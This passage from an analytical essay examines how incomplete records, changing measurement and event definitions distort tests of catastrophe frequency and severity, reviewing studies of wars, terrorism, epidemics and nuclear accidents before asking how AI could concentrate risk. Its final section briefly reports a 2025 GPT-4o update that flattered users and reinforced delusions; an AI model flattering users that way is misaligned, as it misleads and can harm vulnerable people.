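The tests described so far assume that the record lists every event above its threshold and that its compilers counted and measured events the same way throughout. Few long records meet either condition.

### Missing small events

Older records usually miss small events more often than large ones. Suppose the invented record covers a century in which neither frequency nor severity changes, with two events a year above 1,000 deaths and α = 1. The compiler finds every event with more than 10,000 deaths but misses half of the smaller ones from the first 50 years.

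| | First 50 years, as recorded | Last 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Events a year with 1,000 to 10,000 deaths | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Events a year above 10,000 deaths | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All events a year | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Estimated α | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Implied time between million-death events | 275 years | 500 years |

Events seem to have become almost twice as frequent and less severe. The early estimate of α is too low because events above 10,000 deaths make up 18 percent of the events recorded in the early period instead of 10 percent.

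With 55 recorded events in the first half and 100 in the second, the false change in rate is highly significant (p = 0.0003), but the false change in α is not (z = 1.1). An analyst comparing the four models would probably choose the rate-only model, in which million-death events become more common, going from one in 564 years to one in 310. In the model where both rate and severity change, they become less common, going from one in 275 years to one in 500. Both trends are false, because the true frequency was one in 500 years throughout.

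EM-DAT, an international disaster database launched in 1988, has this problem on a large scale. The number of disasters it records each year rises steeply from the 1960s. *Specific Biases*, a page of EM-DAT's documentation, attributes the dominant trend to better communication technology and new efforts to collect data. It says the database probably misses more of the disasters that barely qualify for entry than of the severe ones, and strongly recommends leaving data from before 2000 out of trend analyses. *Geo-Disasters* (2025), which adds locations to EM-DAT's events, finds that the yearly number levels off after 2000. Our World in Data's *Is the number of natural disasters increasing?* attributes only part of the increase to reporting.

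Some studies that use the data start earlier. *Climate-Related Disasters and the Death Toll* (2021) begins in 1960 to avoid reporting bias, on the grounds that records from before then systematically include only the most severe events, but 1960 is still 40 years too early by EM-DAT's own standard.

Even recent data have gaps. According to EM-DAT, seven countries account for about a third of the 275 heatwaves it lists for 2000–2024, and heatwaves in sub-Saharan Africa often go unnoticed. A constant gap creates no trend, but if reporting from the region improves, heatwaves there will seem to become more frequent. Databases of AI incidents have the same problem.

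### The completeness threshold and what it costs

The usual remedy is to discard all events below the completeness threshold, the size above which the record is believed to contain every event. In the first half of the invented record, the threshold is 10,000 deaths. Above that size, both halves have 0.2 events a year and an α of 1, so the false change disappears.

But only about 20 of the 155 recorded events remain. Detecting a fourfold rise in the event rate would now take 25 years of records on each side instead of 2.5. Using event sizes to detect a fall in α from 1 to 0.8 would take about 1,300 years instead of 158.

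Seismologists have the most experience with this problem, because their instruments miss small earthquakes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Magnitude Completeness in Earthquake Catalogs*, write that many claimed discoveries in earthquake forecasting, perhaps most, turned out to be effects of incomplete catalogs. They compare nine ways of using a catalog to estimate the magnitude above which it is complete. The simplest is to choose the magnitude with the most recorded earthquakes, since recorded counts fall below the size at which instruments start missing many of them.

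The method that performed best uses b, the equivalent of α for earthquake magnitudes. When the cut-off is too low, some small earthquakes above it are missing from the catalog, which makes b too low. As the analyst raises the cut-off, b rises, levels off once the remaining catalog is complete, and then fluctuates as fewer earthquakes remain. The analyst then uses the first cut-off at which b is within one standard error of its average over the next half unit of magnitude. In catalogs with a uniform completeness threshold, this was the only one of the nine methods that gave reliable results with as few as 300 events above that threshold.

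The invented record has only 0.2 events a year above its completeness threshold, so collecting 300 would take 1,500 years. The method would also probably give the wrong threshold for the first 50 years. The estimate of α is about 0.83 with a cut-off of 1,000 deaths, 0.79 with 2,000 and 0.78 with 3,000. These differences are smaller than the standard error, which is about 0.11 with 55 events, so α seems stable from the start and the method would give 1,000 deaths as the completeness threshold. The simplest method would fail too, because the smallest events are still the most common. An analyst with so few events needs evidence from outside the record. For example, the share of events in an independently compiled list that also appear in the record gives an estimate of the record's completeness.

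Seismologists have enough data to discard much of it. Mizrahi, Nandan and Wiemer (2020), in *The Effect of Declustering on the Size Distribution of Mainshocks*, started with Californian earthquakes down to magnitude 0 and set their completeness threshold at 3.6. With a b-value close to 1, only about one in 4,000 earthquakes above magnitude 0 is that large.

*Is Earthquake Replenishment Sufficient for Unbiased b-Value Estimation?* (2026) discusses newer estimators that work directly on incomplete catalogs. One relies on the fact that once a network has detected an earthquake, it is generally more likely to detect a later, larger one. This is useful just after a big earthquake, when overlapping signals hide small aftershocks. It would help little with the invented record, where chance determines which of the smaller events are missing, so a compiler who found an event with 2,000 deaths could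 still miss a later one with 3,000.

### When a scale shift looks like a rate shift

A complete record can also mislead, as in the earlier example in which every event became four times as deadly and the event rate seemed to have quadrupled. More generally, if every event becomes c times as deadly, the events that now exceed x deaths are those that would once have exceeded x/c. For a power law that continues below the threshold,

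new exceedance rate above x = λ × (x/(cm))^−α = c^α × λ × (x/m)^−α.

If event sizes follow a power law with tail exponent α, making every event c times as severe multiplies the rate of events above any given size by c^α and leaves α unchanged. Making events c^α times as frequent would have exactly the same effect. For example, if every event becomes twice as deadly, the number above a given size doubles when α = 1, but rises by only 44 percent when α = 0.53, the exponent estimated for interstate wars.

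In Einmahl and colleagues' model, more frequent extremes of a given size are equivalent to more severe extremes at a given frequency. If events above a high threshold become c times as frequent, the size that events exceed with a given small probability grows by a factor of c^γ, where γ = 1/α. With γ = 0.25, which is typical of stock market losses, a threefold rise in the frequency of large losses is the same as a 32 percent rise in their size. Einmahl and colleagues tested daily changes in the S&P 500 from 1968 to 2007 and rejected a constant scale but not a constant γ (p = 0.91). Those results cannot show whether crashes had become more frequent or larger.

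Adding the same number of deaths to every event would make events seem more frequent and α seem higher. In the invented record, 500 extra deaths per event would double the count of events above 1,000 deaths but raise the count above a million by only 0.05 percent. In an example from Bücher and Jennessen, such a constant has no influence on how frequent the most extreme observations are.

Several kinds of data can separate a scale shift from a rate shift:

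- A complete count of smaller events, because a scale shift leaves the total unchanged.
- A bend in the size distribution, like the one at about 1,000 deaths in Richardson's deadly quarrels. If every quarrel became twice as deadly, the bend would move to 2,000 deaths, whereas more frequent quarrels would leave it where it was.
- A separate measure of each event's physical strength. If floods of a given depth are as frequent as before but kill more people, severity has changed.
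- The original evidence, if the apparent change may come from how people measured the events.

Earthquakes in southern California seemed to have been more frequent in the 1930s and 1940s than later, and seismologists had interpreted this as a fall in activity after the magnitude 7.5 Kern County earthquake of 1952. Hutton and Jones (1993), in *Local magnitudes and apparent variations in seismicity rates in Southern California*, found that analysts had systematically overestimated ground motion before 1944, and that a switch to computerized magnitudes in 1975 had slightly lowered later values. With b = 1, overestimating every magnitude by 0.1 raises the count above a fixed magnitude by 26 percent. After rereading the paper records and recalculating the magnitudes by a uniform method, Hutton and Jones found no significant change in the rate of earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more between 1932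 and 1990.

A new way of measuring can also create a false shape shift if it changes some sizes more than others. In 2008, the southern California network introduced a new magnitude scale. *Changes of Reporting Rates in the Southern California Earthquake Catalog* (Tormann, Wiemer and Hauksson, 2010) compares the old and new magnitudes for 2007. Magnitudes fell by 0.13 on average, and the number of events above magnitude 1.8 fell by 32 percent. According to the formula, lowering every magnitude by exactly 0.13 would have reduced that number by a similar amount, 29 percent. But individual changes ranged from an increase of 1.5 to a decrease of 2.3, and b fell from 1.16 to 0.95. An analyst extrapolating from the events above magnitude 1.8 would expect about eight times as many earthquakes above magnitude 7 with the new scale as with the old, even though both sets of magnitudes describe the same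 year of earthquakes.

Death tolls also depend on which deaths are counted. According to EM-DAT, its sources report direct deaths more often than indirect ones, such as deaths from disease after a flood, even though indirect deaths are sometimes more numerous. If compilers began to count indirect deaths, events would seem deadlier and more events would pass the threshold.

### How the threshold affects the result

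A shape shift can also look like a rate shift if the record contains only very large events. When α falls from 1 to 0.8 in the invented record, events above 100,000 deaths become 2.5 times as frequent, rising from two a century to five. Someone who had data on only those events would see the count rise but would have far too few events to detect the change in α. If they assumed the rate had shifted, they would expect events above ten million deaths to become 2.5 times as frequent too, but the true factor is 6.3.

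A change in frequency and a change in severity can also cancel out at a particular threshold. If the event rate halves and α falls to 0.85, the number of events above 100,000 deaths stays the same, but the number above 1,000 halves and the number above ten million doubles. An analyst should therefore count events above several thresholds, all above the completeness threshold.

### What counts as one event

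Suppose a militant group carries out fifty attacks in one campaign, and each kills 40 people. A compiler with a threshold of 25 deaths could list fifty events with 40 deaths each or one event with 2,000. If early compilers listed campaigns and later ones listed attacks, events would seem to have become much more frequent and much less severe. If the threshold were 1,000 deaths, early compilers would list such a campaign once and later ones would leave it out, so events would seem to have become rarer.

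Seismologists often remove aftershocks from a catalog before they estimate long-term rates, keeping only the largest earthquake of each cluster. Mizrahi and colleagues applied several methods of doing this to the same Californian catalog. The number of remaining events differed by a factor of up to 6.1, and b was as much as 30 percent lower than in the full catalog. Most of the methods left a similar number of earthquakes above magnitude 6.4, because the largest event in a cluster is always kept.

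Main earthquakes might really have a different size distribution from aftershocks, so Mizrahi and colleagues also simulated 2,000 catalogs in which the two had the same distribution. Removing aftershocks lowered b in these catalogs too, so the method causes at least part of the fall. A power law with the lower b also predicts that, above some magnitude, there are more main earthquakes than earthquakes of all kinds, which is impossible.

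There is no objective rule for grouping earthquakes or, as Schoenberg warns, terrorist attacks. He doubts that many large attacks are missing from the terrorism data, but notes that people with different political views could classify many of the same events differently, as terrorism, battles or wars. Reclassifying an event would move it from one record to another.

National borders can also split events. EM-DAT's *General Issues* gives the example of a heatwave that affects two neighboring countries with their own rules for counting deaths. EM-DAT records each country's figures separately, so if a country breaks up, one heatwave may become several smaller ones in the record. The largest death toll in Pacifici and colleagues' European data is 20,089, in Italy in July 2003, but they put the deaths from that summer's heatwave at nearly 75,000.

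### Growing exposure

Growing exposure can raise either the rate of events, as when more coal mines open, or their severity, as when more people live on a floodplain and the same flood kills more of them. If deaths per flood follow a power law, scaling them up looks like a rise in the number of deadly floods.

Analysts often correct for population growth by rescaling deaths. *Climate-Related Disasters and the Death Toll* adjusts each death toll to the population at the end of 2019. This adjustment also raises the threshold above which the early record is complete. Suppose a record contains every event with at least 1,000 actual deaths and no smaller ones, and the population has since tripled. Rescaling turns an early event's 1,000 deaths into 3,000. An early event with 400 deaths would count as 1,200, but it is not in the record. After rescaling, the early part of the record is therefore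 complete only for events with at least 3,000 deaths.

If actual death tolls in the invented record stay the same while the population triples, an analyst who counts every rescaled event will find two events a year in both periods, with the early ones three times as severe. An analyst who counts only events above 3,000 rescaled deaths will find two a year in the early period and 0.67 a year in the later one, with no change in severity. The second comparison is the valid one because it uses the same threshold in both periods.

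Rescaling also changes what the data measure. Rescaled deaths are appropriate for judging the risk to an individual, but estimating the chance that an event will kill a million people requires actual deaths.

### European climate losses, 1980–2023

Pacifici and colleagues' study shows how a change in recorded small events can affect a test of extremes. Of their 4,055 records, 2,341 gave an economic loss and 4,039 gave a death toll. They treated the 118 losses above €1.34 billion and the 67 death tolls above 418 as extreme, then tested whether the scedasis function c, which tracks the relative frequency of extremes, was constant. They rejected constancy for both losses (p = 0.001) and deaths (p = 0.018).

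For losses, c fell over the period, which the paper describes as a decline in the frequency of extreme losses. Yet the number of extreme losses per year was fairly stable, while records of smaller losses multiplied. Both can be true because the test compares the dates of extreme losses with the dates of all recorded losses, not with the calendar.

Suppose the 118 extreme losses were spread evenly over the 44 years, but only a quarter of all recorded losses came in the first half. The proportion of losses that were extreme would then be twice the overall average in the first half and two-thirds of it in the second. The estimate of c would fall by a factor of three, even though extreme losses were equally frequent in both halves. The test statistic would be at least √118 × |0.50 − 0.25| = 2.7, more than twice the cut-off of 1.23 that Pacifici and colleagues used.

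The result for losses therefore shows that extremes became a smaller share of recorded events, but not that they became rarer. The fall in c could reflect better reporting of smaller losses, a real increase in them, or both. An analyst could test the calendar dates of the 118 largest losses to find out whether extreme losses became more or less frequent.

The distinction matters for forecasts. With a constant c, Pacifici and colleagues' model allowed for a repeat of the largest recorded loss, about €35 billion, by the end of 2024. When they let c vary, that date moved to the end of 2026. They attribute the delay to the downward trend in c. To the extent that better reporting of small losses caused that trend, the later date does not reflect a lower risk.

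Reporting is a less convincing explanation for the result on deaths, where c was fairly stable until about 2005, fell until about 2018 and then rose. Steadily improving reporting of small events would push c down throughout, so it could not explain the rise on its own.

Pacifici and colleagues found no evidence that γ had changed for either losses or deaths, but they could have missed even a large change in the tail. They used moving windows of about 800 observations, each containing roughly 40 extreme losses or 16 extreme death tolls. By the formula given earlier, the standard error of γ in each window is about 0.2 for losses and 0.4 for deaths, compared with their whole-period estimates of 0.36 and 0.46.

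## What have records of wars, accidents, epidemics and terrorism shown?

Few studies of real catastrophes test both the event rate and the severity distribution. When a study reports a change in only one, the other may have stayed the same, or the researchers may not have tested it. One study that tested both found that terrorist groups attack more often as they grow, but their attacks do not become deadlier.

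### Terrorism: more attacks, but not deadlier ones

*The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* (Clauset and Kristian Gleditsch, 2012) examines whether a group's later attacks come faster than its early ones and whether they kill more people. It covers attacks by nearly 400 organizations between 1968 and 2008, and measures time by each group's experience instead of by the calendar.

Clauset and Gleditsch expected terrorist groups to attack more often as they grew, because planning attacks takes people. In their model, each attack brings in recruits, who form new cells. Each cell needs as long as before to prepare an attack, but more cells are preparing attacks at the same time. In a simulation of 10,000 groups that grew this way, the typical delay before the next attack was inversely proportional to the number of attacks so far. If the first delay is a year, such a group carries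 out its 10th attack 2.8 years after its first, and its 100th after 5.2 years. They found strong evidence of this acceleration in the real data, and religious groups accelerated fastest.

Records of terrorist attacks have shown no evidence that deaths per attack depend on a group's size or experience. Deaths per attack followed roughly the same power law for small and large groups, and for new and experienced ones. Large groups kill more people because they attack more often.

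A group with a long history of attacks is still more likely to have carried out at least one very deadly one. Suppose each attack has a 1 percent chance of killing more than 50 people. A group's hundredth attack is no more likely to be that deadly than its first, but the chance of at least one such attack among the first hundred is 63 percent. Someone who compared groups by their deadliest attack would wrongly conclude that practice makes attacks deadlier.

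The study's main weakness is that the groups with many attacks are the ones that survived. Clauset and Gleditsch acknowledge that severe attacks can bring repression and police action, but their model leaves out how states respond. If states tended to destroy groups whose attacks were growing deadlier, those groups would contribute few late attacks, and the data could fail to show a real link between experience and severity.

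The result also does not show whether terrorism as a whole has changed, because the worldwide rate depends on how many groups are active and how experienced they are. Clauset and Gleditsch write that the power law for deaths per attack has held for 40 years, even as suicide attacks spread and many groups ended. Schoenberg's criticism of Clauset and Woodard, described earlier, casts some doubt on this.

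### Epidemics: a changing rate and an assumption about severity

Marani and colleagues (2021) treated the distribution of epidemic intensity as stable and let the rate of occurrence vary. This assumption let them use the many moderate epidemics on record to estimate how the risk of an extreme one has changed. But if vaccines, treatment or faster travel have changed the ratio of extreme to moderate epidemics, the estimate for extreme ones will be wrong even if the rate is known precisely.

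*Global, regional, and national impact of epidemic disasters on health workforce equality* counts 1,185 epidemics from 1990 to 2019. It reports increases over time in many poorer countries, especially in Latin America, Southeast Asia and Africa south of the Sahara. If the events are independent, comparing the two halves of a record this size gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of about 18 percent in the worldwide rate. A change in a single country is much harder to detect. Even in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had the most epidemics (72), the rate would have to roughly double for the same chance of detection. As with the disasters in EM-DAT, part of any increase may come from better reporting.

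### Nuclear accidents: fewer events and a heavier tail

The rate and the severity distribution of nuclear accidents both seem to have changed, but at different times. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) compiles 174 events from 1946 to 2014, at reactors and elsewhere in the nuclear fuel cycle, that each caused at least one death or $50,000 in property damage. The cost of each event, in 2013 dollars, includes damage, cleanup, evacuation, lost output, fines and $6 million per death. Small events often go unreported, so the paper bases its analysis on those that cost at least $20 million.

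The number of accidents depends on how many reactors there are, and that number grew sharply until about 1990. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), which used an earlier and smaller version of the record, gives raw counts, not adjusted for that growth. It reports 0.55 incidents a year in the industry's early decades, 3.6 a year between the accidents at Three Mile Island (1979) and Chernobyl (1986), and slightly more than 2 a year after that.

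Wheatley and colleagues divided the yearly counts by the number of reactors in operation. From 1970 to 2014, the rate per reactor fell by about 5 percent a year, and the estimated slope is nearly five times its standard error. Separate trends before and after Chernobyl fit better than a single trend (AIC 159 versus 165). Neither slope differs significantly from zero, but the fitted rate drops between the two trends from about 10 events per 1,000 reactors a year to about 4. The AIC includes no penalty for choosing the date, so the evidence for a sudden drop is somewhat weaker than these values imply.

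The costs seem to have changed earlier, around the time of Three Mile Island. Of the events above $20 million, 44 happened before 1980 and 59 after. The median cost fell from $283 million to $77 million. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejected the hypothesis that the two sets of costs came from the same distribution (p = 0.015), but found no difference between the 1980s and later years (p = 0.98).

The typical event became less expensive, but the distribution of costs developed a heavier tail. Before 1980, the share of events above a given cost fell exponentially as that cost rose. The later costs fit a power law with α between 0.5 and 0.6. Later events were less likely than early ones to exceed any given cost up to about $6 billion, but more likely to exceed any higher cost.

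Summarizing each period with a single exponent would hide this pattern. A power law with a minimum of $20 million has an α of 0.26 if its median is $283 million and 0.51 if its median is $77 million. An analyst who compared these exponents would conclude that the tail had become lighter. That would be a mistake, because the early costs did not follow a power law.

### How strong is the evidence for a heavier nuclear tail?

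The evidence that moderate losses became rarer is better than the evidence that extreme ones became more common. Half of the early events cost more than $283 million, compared with about 23 percent of the later ones according to the fitted power law. The test result was significant because of differences this large. Only three events cost more than $10 billion: Chernobyl, a 1995 accident at Tsuruga in Japan, and Fukushima in 2011. All three happened after 1980, but so did 59 of the 103 events. If cost were unrelated to date, there would be an 18 percent chance of the three costliest events all falling in the later period.

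The costs also changed from one version of the record to the next. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) used an enlarged record of 216 events, 104 of which cost at least $20 million. A University of Sussex news article, *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say* (Hakner, 2016), lists the fifteen costliest. It puts Chernobyl at $259 billion, up from $32 billion in the 2015 paper, and Three Mile Island at $11 billion, up from $2.8 billion.

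Five accidents from the 1950s were among the fifteen costliest in the 2015 paper, including one at the Rocky Flats plant in the United States that cost $8.2 billion. None of them is on the 2016 paper's list, although an accident costing $1 billion was large enough to be included. The 2016 paper excludes risks from nuclear weapons except at facilities that also serve civilian purposes, which may explain some of the omissions. The tail of the cost distribution before Three Mile Island therefore depends heavily on what counts as a nuclear energy accident.

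Better reporting could explain part of the fall in the median. Wheatley and colleagues think the industry probably responded to Three Mile Island by both improving safety and reporting more events. If the early record misses many losses between $20 million and $100 million, its median is too high. But reporting more small events would make the later tail look lighter and raise the recorded accident rate, so it cannot explain the heavier tail or the fall in accidents per reactor.

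Uneven coverage could affect the recorded rate. The sources for the 2015 record included press releases, official filings and newspaper articles in English. For 1980–2014, the record has 7.4 events per 1,000 reactor-years in North America and 2.5 in Western Europe. Costly events may have been about three times as frequent at North American reactors as at Western European ones, or the record may miss many events outside North America. If it misses many in Asia, the growing share of reactors there would lower the recorded rate even if the true rate stayed the same.

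Wheatley and colleagues also suspect that the worst accidents, which they call "dragon-kings", follow a separate distribution. The three costliest events after 1980 are larger than expected from the power law for the others, but the difference is not significant at the 5 percent level (p is about 0.1). Four events released far more radiation than the rest (p = 0.04), but they include a 1957 accident at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union and Three Mile Island itself, so they are not evidence of a change after 1979.

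Forecasts depend on whether the worst accidents follow a different statistical distribution from the rest. The 2015 paper's models imply that a year with losses as large as Fukushima's occurs between about once every 75 years and once every 185 years. The 2016 paper describes nuclear accidents as "decreasing in frequency, but increasing in severity". The claim about severity can apply only to the most extreme accidents, because the typical accident became less costly.

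### Wars: the disputed case

Clauset tested the rate and severity of the 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003. The gaps between wars were consistent with a constant rate (p = 0.13), and the sizes of the 51 largest wars were consistent with a single power law (p = 0.78). But neither p-value depends on the order in which the gaps or sizes occurred, so a slow trend could easily go unnoticed.

Clauset also ran simulations that take the order of wars into account. He kept the real starting dates, gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical sizes, and counted the large wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Only five large wars began in the 64 years from 1940 to 2003, but 62 percent of the simulated histories had a period at least that long with five or fewer. Ten large wars began from 1914 to 1939, and 11 percent of the simulated histories had a period at least that violent.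 Because the starting dates never change, the simulations test for changes in the severity of wars but not in the rate at which they begin.

The simulation makes a quiet period look less surprising because it counts quiet periods anywhere in the record. Comparing the years before and after 1940 directly gives stronger evidence of a change, though still not enough. If 24 large wars fall at random over 181 years, the last 64 years contain five or fewer about 10 percent of the time. An analyst who chose 1940 after seeing the data would have to adjust that probability upwards.

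The main objection to Clauset's finding, which he acknowledges, is that it rests on few large wars. The ratio of the later rate of large wars to the earlier rate has a rough 95 percent interval of 0.18 to 1.3. These counts do not rule out a fall of four-fifths, although Clauset concludes that any change cannot have been dramatic.

He uses absolute numbers of wars and deaths, and warns against dividing them by a measure of exposure without good reason. World population has grown so much that deaths per person would nearly always seem to decline. Wars per pair of states would also seem to decline, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of states. He sees little evidence that the number or size of wars grows in proportion to population.

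Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, reach a different conclusion from almost the same data, 95 interstate wars from 1816 to 2007. They test only severity, by modelling the whole distribution of battle deaths, including its power-law tail, and looking for a date when it changed. They find evidence that wars became less deadly, with the change most likely in 1950.

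A test that uses the whole distribution of war sizes has more power than one based only on the largest wars, but most of its evidence comes from small and medium-sized wars because they are the most common. The date of the change is also uncertain. *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, an article from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), reports that an earlier analysis by Cunen and Hjort put the clearest change in 1965.

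### Breaks around the world wars

In *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (2020), the published version of the study mentioned earlier, Fagan, Knight and colleagues criticize the analysis that produced the 1965 date for allowing only one change and assuming a particular form for the distribution. If severity rose before the First World War and fell after the Second, a model with a single change cannot show both.

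Fagan and colleagues' method lists wars by starting date and divides the list into segments. It scores each possible division by how well a separate distribution fits each segment, and adds a penalty for every break between segments. It doesn't assume a formula for the distribution, and it gives extra weight to the tail. The researchers used two kinds of penalty and were most confident in breaks found with both.

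One study analyzed interstate, civil and colonial wars together with wars between non-state groups. Both penalties gave breaks at 1913 and 1946. Dividing deaths by world population also gave possible breaks at 1883 and 1994, but the results differed more between the two penalties. A second dataset gave other possible breaks, including in the 1840s and the mid-1930s. The study found no change in wars between non-state groups alone.

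Requiring a break to appear under both penalties is important because each one often gives false alarms. In simulated records with no change, one penalty produced at least one break about 45 percent of the time, and the other produced three or more breaks about 64 percent of the time. A break that appears under both is more credible, but both can produce the same false break because they are applied to the same wars in the same order.

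This method cannot detect a change in the event rate. If every gap between wars doubled, the breaks would still fall between the same wars. It also does not show how severity changed. Fagan and colleagues interpret a break as a change in the power-law exponent, but that is correct only if the wars on both sides follow power laws with the same minimum. A change in the scale of the distribution would also produce a break.

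A change in the mix of civil and interstate wars can also change the share of wars that are large, even if neither kind becomes more or less severe. Clauset notes that civil wars are about three times as numerous as interstate wars and tend to be smaller, which is partly why he leaves them out. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) adds that interstate wars are far more likely to end in a negotiated peace, though how this affects their size is unclear. If, for example, 25 percent of interstate wars and 5 percent of civil wars are large, the share of large wars falls from 15 to 9 percent when civil wars go from half of all wars to four-fifths.

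The death tolls can be very uncertain. Fagan and colleagues give the example of the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China, which by most estimates killed at least 20 million people, including civilians and victims of famine. The dataset lists about 111,000 battle deaths for the rebellion's second phase and an unknown number for its first. A higher figure could make the nineteenth century look much more violent and might change the timing of the breaks.

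Jacobs and Chen (2026), in *Pi-Change*, reanalyzed the same data using wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Their method puts a higher penalty on breaks far from dates the analyst already considers plausible. They chose 1914 and 1939, and the method gave breaks at 1913 and 1946, the same as in the earlier study. With a constant penalty, it gave several more breaks.

This agreement is weak confirmation, because the data were the same and the penalty favored dates near the world wars. The model is also unsuitable for detecting a change in shape. Jacobs and Chen describe severity with a gamma distribution, which has a thin tail. They keep its shape fixed and let its scale change at each break. The best estimate of that scale is proportional to average severity, so the method in effect compares averages. A segment that contains both world wars will have a very high average even if α never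 changed.

### Did the French Revolution change the tail?

In *Testing Clausewitz*, Cederman, Warren and Sornette (2011) apply extreme value theory to battle deaths in interstate wars over the past five centuries. They find that the tail of the distribution changed shape, and link this to the mass nationalism that followed the French Revolution and to states' capacity to mobilize their people. They argue that neither population growth nor new weapons can explain the change.

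*The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) argues that wars in Europe were both more common and bloodier on average before the French Revolution, and that the nineteenth century was extraordinarily peaceful. This doesn't show that the largest wars became less likely, because average severity is a poor guide to the most extreme cases. Wars could have become rarer and typically smaller while the largest became more likely, much as seems to have happened with nuclear accidents.

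Early records may also omit many small wars, which would make the early tail look too heavy. That could hide a later increase in tail heaviness or create a false decrease, but not a false increase.

The table groups the studies by what changed.

| Record and study | Event rate | Severity distribution | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism, nearly 400 groups: *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* | Rises as a group grows | No change found | Groups with many attacks are survivors |
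| Historical epidemics: Marani and colleagues | Varies | Treated as stable | A change in shape would make estimates for extreme epidemics wrong |
| Nuclear accidents, 103 above $20 million: Wheatley and colleagues | Fell per reactor, with a drop after 1986 | Median fell and tail became heavier after 1979 | Only three events cost more than $10 billion |
| 95 interstate wars, 1823–2003: Clauset | No change found | No change found | Too few large wars to rule out a big change |
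| 95 interstate wars, 1816–2007: Nygård and colleagues | No test | Changed, most likely in 1950 | Evidence comes mainly from smaller wars |
| Wars of all kinds: Fagan and colleagues | No test | Breaks at 1913 and 1946, and possibly at other dates | The mix of wars may have changed |
| Wars of all kinds: Jacobs and Chen | No test | Breaks at 1913 and 1946 | Compares averages and favors dates near the world wars |
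| Interstate wars over five centuries: Cederman and colleagues | No test | Shape of the tail changed after the French Revolution | Early records may miss small wars |

### Can the studies of wars all be right?

The findings about wars conflict less than they seem to. Clauset simulated how often wars are large, while Nygård and colleagues looked for a change anywhere in the distribution of war sizes. Both could be right if most wars after 1950 killed fewer people but the largest remained as likely as before. Clauset's data also begin in 1823, after the change that Cederman and colleagues describe, so a constant distribution since then is compatible with that change.

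The breaks at 1913 and 1946 are harder to interpret because they depend so much on the two world wars. If the two deadliest wars between 1816 and 2007 had begun at random times, there would have been about a 24 percent chance of their starting within 25 years of each other, as the world wars did. If the First World War helped cause the Second, tests that treat them as independent overstate the evidence for a separate violent period.

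Even if large wars have become rarer, the remaining risk is considerable. Clauset's model implies a war at least as deadly as the Second World War about once every 161 years. If large wars now occur only as often as they did from 1940 to 2003, but their sizes follow the same distribution as before, a war that deadly would occur about once every 270 years, a chance of roughly 30 percent in any century.

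## How could AI make catastrophes worse without making them more frequent?

Nuclear accidents seem to have become rarer per reactor while the worst of them became more likely to be extremely costly. Some researchers expect AI to have a similar effect on other kinds of catastrophe. Their argument has three premises:

- AI changes how far some events spread, or how much harm they do, more than it changes how many events begin.
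- Only a few events change in this way.
- Small events make up most of any count.

If all three are true, the number of catastrophes stays about the same while very large ones become more likely. A steady count is then weak evidence that the risk is unchanged.

The closest published versions of the argument come from finance and insurance. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, expect AI to calm markets from day to day but make extreme losses more likely. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, see signs that AI incidents are becoming rarer per unit of use while the largest losses grow.

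In the invented record (two events a year above 1,000 deaths, with α = 1), 99 events in 100 kill fewer than 100,000 people, so the premise about small events already holds. Most of the disagreement is over the two premises about AI.

### An example with two kinds of event

Suppose 1 percent of the events in the invented record now come from a second distribution, which starts at 100,000 deaths and has α = 0.5. The other 99 percent follow the old one. Two events a year still occur, but the exceedance rate for a million deaths becomes

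1.98 × 1,000^−1 + 0.02 × 10^−0.5 = 0.0020 + 0.0063 = 0.0083 a year.

Million-death events therefore go from one in 500 years to about one in 120.

| Deaths exceeded | Original record | With 1% of events from the second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 10,000 | 5 years | 4.6 years |
| 100,000 | 50 years | 25 years |
| 1,000,000 | 500 years | 120 years |
| 10,000,000 | 5,000 years | 455 years |

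An observer would expect about 40 events in 20 years, with or without the change. The expected number of the new kind is 0.4, so there is a 67 percent chance of seeing none. Seeing one event above 100,000 deaths would also be weak evidence, because the old distribution alone gives an expected 0.4 such events in that time.

Suppose someone starts out thinking the change is as likely as not. After 20 years without an event that kills more than 100,000 people, they should lower its probability to 40 percent. After 20 years with at least one such event, they should raise it to 62 percent if they know nothing about the event's size. However, a single event that kills just over 100,000 people is no evidence either way, while one that kills ten million favors the change by about four to one.

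Fitting a single power law to all the events would again hide most of the change. The estimate of α would fall only from 1 to about 0.95, which implies a million-death event every 350 years when the true interval is 120 years.

The example shows what could be missed in a record of catastrophes, but its 1 percent and exponent of 0.5 are invented. The case for a real change therefore depends on whether AI could plausibly produce a second distribution like this one.

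### One fault that reaches many users

A shared supplier can replace many small failures with one large one. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a failure once every ten years on average, independently of one another. A record of these firms lists about 100 failures a year. Then all the firms adopt the same AI model, and faults in the model that hit every firm at once now cause 5 percent of each firm's failures. Each firm still has a failure once every ten years on average, but the record now lists about 95 single-firm failures a year and, about once every 200 years, a failure at all 1,000 firms at the same time.

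The AI industry is concentrated enough that a single flaw affecting many users at once is a concern. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) provide the models for more than 80 percent of deployments, and three cloud companies provide about 60 percent of the computing that AI agents run on. They point out that fraudsters can deceive human employees too, but no single update changes every employee at once, as it can with AI agents that share a model. When OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable in 2025, many people found that it flattered users and reinforced delusions, and the company reversed the update a week later.

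Several things could also limit how far a fault spreads. Trout and colleagues note that each provider offers several families of models that fail in different ways, and that most application developers have a backup ready from another provider. Frequent updates also give hidden weaknesses less time to cause harm. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that could spread across many agents, but none had caused a major loss when Trout and colleagues wrote in July 2026.

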